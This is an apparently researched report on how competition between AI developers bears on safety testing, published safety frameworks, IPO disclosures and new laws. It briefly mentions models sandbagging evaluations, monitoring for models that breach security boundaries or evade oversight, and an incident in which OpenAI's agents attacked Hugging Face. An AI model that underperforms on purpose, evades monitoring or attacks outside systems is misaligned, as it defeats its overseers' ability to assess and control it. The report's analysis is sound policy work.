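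The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. When one player chose Unsafe, the odds that the other would do so in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. But Fernández Domingos and Han found this by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, which makes it weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs in general risk-taking, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have settled into careful or reckless play early on and reacted little to each other's moves from round to round.

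The paper's title emphasizes the effect of falling behind, which is one of its less certain findings. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

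### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Most of the models were small, cheap versions. The table gives the range for the three Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
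| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to people on average, but a larger difference is that most of the models varied their play much less than people did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the games by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95 per cent of its games in three mostly safe patterns and Claude Opus 5 played all of its games in two. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its games fitted none of the eleven. Opus 5 also reacted to the level of risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest.

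When the instructions described the executive of a model's company as risk-loving rather than risk-averse, the model chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Human players' measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team ran its main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The outcome of a simulated race that uses language models as stand-ins for executives therefore probably depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the task.

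### From players to companies

The human experiment shows that people will take large private risks to avoid losing a race, and suggests that they take more of these risks when a rival takes them too. It cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because it had no comparison group without a rival. It also leaves out what makes the real race so worrying, which is that an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the decision. A player who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings.

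Companies also differ from the players, who were strangers playing for a few pounds over 20 minutes. Companies can talk to each other, their boards can overrule a manager, and they have reputations to protect. The players could see each other's choices and accumulated risk after every round, while developers mostly have to guess at their rivals' safety work, so a company that wrongly believes its rivals are cutting corners may respond as if they were.

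The most useful result for policy may be that, contrary to prediction, raising the maximum penalty from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference. If companies behaved the same way, raising already heavy fines might achieve less than evidence that rivals were being careful. One short game is weak evidence for this, but the result is consistent with the coordination game, in which a company that trusts its rival to pause prefers to pause too.

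### Shortened tests and late documents

The best-known case of competition reducing safety work is at OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks testers found (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless".

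Eight sources make the shorter timetable credible, but all are unnamed, and outsiders cannot check what the tests left out. A shorter timetable can also result from faster testing, since automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks. When a journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework and neither confirmed nor denied the figures.

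Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had already criticised the company under his own name. He left in 2024 after disagreements with the leadership about safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites his complaint that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike had inside knowledge and little to gain by complaining publicly, but his complaint was about the company's general priorities and did not identify a particular test that OpenAI skipped to beat a rival.

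Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release. It published the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later, so people used the model before outsiders could read about those tests. The delay doesn't prove that Google tested the model late or that a rival's launch made it hurry.

In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The timing is fair to criticize, but it is not evidence that Anthropic rushed its testing, and Amodei had asked for a common limit, which did not yet exist.

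These cases support the claim that developers have sometimes put speed ahead of thorough testing or prompt disclosure. They are much weaker evidence that a specific move by a rival caused a specific safety decision. An outsider could establish that only with internal messages or testimony from the people who set the launch date.

### What a new model is worth

Anthropic's share prospectus shows the commercial pressure more clearly. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and risks to investors, and can be sued for misleading them. Reporters saw a confidential draft in September 2026, and Anthropic published its filing on 26 October.

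In the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Wang and Soni. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue. That figure comes from a single Turkish newspaper, and it doesn't measure how much revenue a six-week delay would lose. A company that replaces its models every few months will earn most of its money from new ones even if customers would have been content with the old ones.

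Delay is riskier for a developer when customers pay by usage, because they can move work to a better or cheaper model without waiting for a subscription to run out. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue came from customers who paid this way (Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026), and many customers have no long-term contract.

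Anthropic's costs are much harder to reduce. Muppidi and Hirsch report that its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion. It can cancel some of them, including one with SpaceX, but it must pay for others whether or not it uses the computers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily available investments at the end of June, so default was not close, but it had committed to spending that makes sense only if revenue keeps rising quickly.

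Investors were paying for that growth too. In September, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, roughly twice the valuation in its previous private funding round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The filing gave investors reason to expect more growth, since customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were now spending about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

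Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) blames much of the slowdown on the models, writing that people disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention in another Anthropic model and claims that customers use less AI in the summer, so model quality may not explain everything. If he is broadly right, customers responded within months when a developer's models fell behind.

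Other evidence suggests that a developer has more time than this. In a note written before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Many companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into how they write and check software, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. A short delay would probably do little harm to a developer with customers like these. The developer has less protection when it competes for new customers, who have nothing to replace.

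Pressure also varies between companies. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that can support them, while Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI. But a company can hurry to protect its market position even when it doesn't need the money. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card.

Anthropic told investors that its caution might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, Yeni Şafak reports from the prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out the company's duties as a public benefit corporation. These disclosures make it harder for shareholders who read them before buying to claim they were not warned. The Indian Express reports that the filing also disclosed a delay in training a powerful model because of security concerns, so commercial pressure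 does not settle every decision.

### Pressure inside the company

Customers can see a delayed launch, but not how a developer uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a flaw in one model could pass into later models and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

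Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's business plan as centering on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on the activity it considers especially hard to make safe. He also concludes that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

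Internal use of a new model is a stronger test of a developer's restraint than release. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period for research use of a new frontier model. This delays Anthropic in the part of the race that matters most to its plan, and customers are unlikely to reward it for something they cannot observe. But 14 days is short compared with the months that usually separate leading American developers, so the wait may not set Anthropic back very much.

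### When safety helps a company compete

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a race to the top. His commercial argument, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025), is that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities help to avoid disaster. A bank that lets an AI agent move money, for instance, has a reason to pay for one that follows instructions. If careful developers win such customers, their rivals must improve to compete.

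The best evidence that safety attracts customers is the growth of Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually cautious. Its revenue increased twelvefold in 2025 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, it overtook OpenAI. But the newspaper connects that rise with the release of Claude Code, a capable product that many programmers wanted. Customers may have chosen Claude because it was safe, because it wrote good code, or because good code and reliable behaviour are hard to separate. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

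The company told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, as Wang and Soni report. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. If safety already reliably won business, the company would probably have given safety work a larger share and made a firmer claim to investors.

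Investors could also reward caution, since accidents are expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls AI misbehaviour a real investment risk that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

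Insurers might have a similar effect by charging careful developers less. But the saving would change a launch date only if it exceeded several weeks of sales from a new model.

Recruits have a more direct influence, because a developer cannot build a frontier model without a few highly skilled people, and some of them care deeply about safety. Amodei says that recruits told other companies why they had turned them down. This is plausible, but it is his own account, and he does not say how many companies changed a practice as a result. Anthropic was founded by OpenAI researchers who left because they were worried about safety. Their departure gave OpenAI a rival with a reason to advertise its own caution, but it also added another company to the race, which makes restraint harder in most of the formal models.

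The race to the top probably works best for qualities that customers can notice and directly benefit from, such as an agent that does what its user asked. It gives companies much less reason to spend money on preventing harm to outsiders, or to slow down research that nobody outside the company can see. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic cannot remove by itself.

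## What published safety frameworks require, and whether companies follow them

A developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough. A safety framework settles part of what counts as safe enough before anyone knows how much a particular launch will be worth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls one part of its approach a "forcing function", meaning that a public goal pushes the company to do safety work it might otherwise neglect in favor of commercial priorities.

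### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient one to follow from start to finish, and biological weapons are its clearest example.

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if AI could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the relevant ability, AI must add something that older tools did not offer, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself currently qualify. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, approves the description of each threat.

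The company has a lot of discretion even at this stage. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, which it said did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can study their development fully without classified information. Requiring that a danger be measurable makes the later steps possible, but it also means the company can drop even a serious danger from the list because it is hard to test.

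OpenAI then sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those novices could have done with the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningful", so the people applying the threshold have to decide how much help qualifies.

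Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with warning scores it set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence together, so a high score alone does not establish that the model has crossed a threshold.

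OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer usually runs the tests itself, on its own schedule. After reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

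Even with better tests, companies will still need judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to choose safeguards before releasing it. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. It might monitor use closely enough to catch people before they do much harm, or give access only to people it trusts. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

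*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. The objection is fair, since one reviewer could accept a filter that stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests and another could reject it, and both would be following the framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The person responsible for the company's growth therefore also decides whether a model is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns of the problem and is willing to act.

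OpenAI publishes the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for a major release, though it may summarise or redact them. Publication is most useful before a launch, when objections can still affect the decision to release, but Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model.

OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework. If a rule becomes inconvenient, the company can openly rewrite it, which will usually harm the company less than breaking it.

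### How the current frameworks differ

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, under which it assesses and reduces risks before they become critical, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly.

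In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a new framework that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The framework drops an earlier pledge to pause if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
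|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Misuse, misaligned AI, automated AI research |
| **At a threshold** | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has set standards for them | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | Safety case and safeguards, with earlier action at tracked levels |
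| **Internal use** | Covers major new agents, and any model at Critical | Risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Covers large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve in some cases | Internal governance body |
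| **Outside review** | When OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models, or if the trust asks | "Where required or appropriate" |
| **Changes to the text** | Leadership decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board approves after consulting the trust | The company revises it; four versions since May 2024 |

The trust in Anthropic's column is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and selects some of its directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

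Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes both among the twelve it lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first common element the paper lists is capability thresholds.

Companies can promise very different things under similar headings. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include one. Both companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they would reach it at different times and respond differently.

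An OpenAI model would reach the Critical threshold if it were a better research scientist than any person, or if, for several months, it helped the company improve its models five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold would be met if AI doubled the rate of progress, or if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Progress compounds, so if an ordinary year of larger computers and better algorithms is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double the rate is equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

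If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024 and AI researchers cut this to 10, Anthropic would be at or near its threshold, while OpenAI would not reach the speed it specified until the time fell to 4 weeks. But OpenAI has promised a stronger response at that point. It would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has promised to keep and analyse complete logs of its AI development, run security projects and publish its findings. It recommends much stronger security and monitoring for the industry but does not commit to them unilaterally.

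Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed but AI tools kept it constant, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count this, because it is trying to detect progress that keeps accelerating. That is a sensible definition of recursive self-improvement, but it means the company could come to rely on AI for much of its research before the strongest rules applied.

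Companies also differ in who can approve changes to their frameworks. At Anthropic the chief executive can propose a change but needs the board's approval, while at OpenAI the chief executive can approve one. Board approval has not made changes rare at Anthropic, which has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of those revisions strengthened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind also strengthened its framework that month by raising its security standard for models that people could misuse.

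### How the frameworks spread

METR first proposed safety frameworks, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with new laws. Anthropic adopted its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its framework that December, as OpenAI (2025) says in an update on its voluntary commitments. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024.

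Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

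Since the three best-known frameworks already existed, the Seoul commitments mattered more for companies that had none. The deadline seems to have prompted some of them to publish. Meta's first framework appeared in February 2025, and METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks, compiled before the 2026 revisions, includes ten of the original signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. The other six signatories, including IBM and France's Mistral, are not on the list. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, the week before the summit, but OpenAI did not publish its revision until April.

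The companies have also openly borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. The thresholds for biological weapons are especially similar. OpenAI's refers to novices with a basic technical background, and Anthropic's refers to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

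Shared wording lets outsiders compare what the companies promise, but it is weak evidence of coordination. A company can copy a definition without giving up any revenue, so its rivals learn little from the copy about whether it would actually stop. The frameworks also prescribe different responses to the same danger. If a model could help experts design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses, while OpenAI would halt development until it had a standard for safeguards.

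OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer to a common standard for handling inconclusive tests. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required its staff to make the case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice can require a company to pay for safeguards that later prove unnecessary.

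### When a threshold changed what a company did

Anthropic applied this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Each level is a set of protections. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help.

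The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic gave some trusted users exemptions, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. It had published its plans for these protections the previous October, so the framework had prompted preparation at least seven months before the launch.

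Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are one of the best cases of a framework changing a company's conduct. No law required a filter at the time, few customers would pay more for one, and it can annoy biologists by blocking legitimate questions. Anthropic might have added the same protections without a framework, since its leaders had long worried about biological weapons, but the framework's threshold set a deadline for the work. There is no public evidence that the safeguards delayed the launch, so the case shows that a framework can make a company spend money, but not whether it can make a company delay a launch.

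Anthropic also relaxed two of its rules shortly before the launch. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May, about a week before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that the biological threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the company changed the standard just as it was about to apply, and readers of the framework could not tell whether Anthropic would have met the old one.

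OpenAI faced a similar decision with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI had already begun to require monitoring of training and tests in which its most capable models used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then extended this requirement to all use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

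The monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, so the threshold imposed a real burden. It is less clear that the framework led to everything else OpenAI did that month, because the company was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which would have given it reasons to tighten security even without a framework.

### Missed and rewritten promises

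The Astra decision also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 text specifies no safeguards for a model at Critical. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might be at Critical, the company still described the update as future work. By then it had paused many Astra projects, but some training and testing continued under new security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical, and two days later the company released it with restrictions.

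Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The company could argue that its new security rules were the missing standard and that "expect" is not a commitment. But a framework is meant to set the standard before the model arrives, and OpenAI wrote this one while the model was in training, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare it with.

The same document is ambiguous about which models need safeguards before internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the High capability level for cyberattacks. But the document's explanation of the danger refers to models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A company in a hurry could read the rule as applying only to models with both abilities. In August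 OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools.

Anthropic has documented its own breaches. After the first year of its policy, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced a test of autonomy that the policy named without first changing the policy.
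- It left basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model out of some tests.
- It did not design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, which is probably true of the three-day delay. In response, it doubled the interval between tests to six months, gave itself more freedom to choose the tests and removed the fixed safety margin. It had good reasons, since staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But if a company revises its rules whenever it fails to meet them, its policy will get weaker while its compliance record stays good. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the lapses, because outsiders would probably never have discovered the missing techniques.

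It can be hard to tell whether a company is correcting its safety framework or weakening it, as OpenAI's 2025 revision shows. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it took appropriate precautions. The change was smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI used to rate models after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could already qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the rating. OpenAI called that method flawed and replaced it with a fuller assessment of each safeguard. However, the new requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk is harder for outsiders to check than the old limit of "medium or below".

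Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's show some of these changes. Its reviewers rely on public data and the companies' own answers, so they can easily detect a rewritten promise by comparing two versions of a text, but they are much less likely to detect a skipped test or a documented safeguard that is barely implemented. A company may also score better than an equally careful one because it publishes more.

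Companies can also assess their own progress. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of these goals. It had written an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it had launched ambitious research projects. Launching projects is much easier than making them succeed, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for them.

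Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic's employees may be better placed than the reviewers to find a serious breach. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns publicly.

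### What the law adds

California was the first American state to make frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

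Before this law, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly its reputation. Now it can also be fined, but the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Because each added promise is another the company can be fined for breaking, a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by writing separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and said then that its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents describe some dangerous abilities in almost the same words. For example, the top tier for cyberattacks in the legal document matches the Critical threshold in the voluntary one. But OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development until it has specified safeguards, appears only in the voluntary document.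 In the legal document, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. A regulator might still try to rely on the stricter promise, since OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices.

The legal document is broader in other ways. It counts risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also covers nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. Developers must assess both under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and prefers to address it by monitoring use after release. The law has therefore led OpenAI to cover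 the subject again, but there is no firm threshold for it yet.

The European code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

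Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would have equalled about two hours of sales, while a European fine of 3 per cent of revenue would have been about $138 million. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to outweigh what a company gains by developing a frontier model faster, although a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules could also drive customers away.

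New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further than California by adding an audit rule in SB 315. California legislators removed compulsory outside audits from SB 53 before it passed.

Companies still choose their own thresholds under the American laws, and can lower them if they publish the change. Internal use of models also remains lightly regulated. OpenAI's legal document covers the models it has released, but for models used only inside the company, it covers only some cases where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's newest account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further. It describes isolated environments for research,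 alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

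## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Safety frameworks mostly cover how a developer handles its own models. Some also contain rules about other companies' models, and those rules can determine whether the developer stops when it reaches a dangerous capability.

An unconditional promise to stop depends only on the company's own situation. A developer might promise, for example, not to train a more capable model until it can protect the current one from theft. If it can't, it has to stop, even if every rival carries on. A conditional promise also depends on what rivals do, so the same developer might stop only if the other leading companies have met the same standard.

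A company that makes an unconditional safety promise can fall behind its rivals. It can avoid this by making the promise depend on how careful its rivals are, but then the promise has no effect unless the company can find that out.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The company worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

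OpenAI was promising very little enmity towards a careful rival, in the terms of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. If companies really don't mind losing to each other, they have much less reason to cut corners.

However, the promise has two large gaps. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, and the promise applies only if the rival is ahead. If Anthropic had a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 50 per cent chance, Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that neither company was clearly first.

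The clause has had no visible effect on any decision. OpenAI has not publicly invoked it, even though Anthropic's best model scored slightly above OpenAI's on a general index in November 2026. The 2025 framework that governs OpenAI's releases contains no similar duty, and the company's November 2026 statement proposes shared standards instead.

Under its Charter, OpenAI would hold back if a rival was careful, but most of the clauses that developers have written since then allow a company to show less restraint when a rival is careless.

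### What Anthropic promised before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the protections required at each level of model capability. The company would pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

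The policy always contained an exception to this, though it was narrow in the first version. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund point out that this change made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

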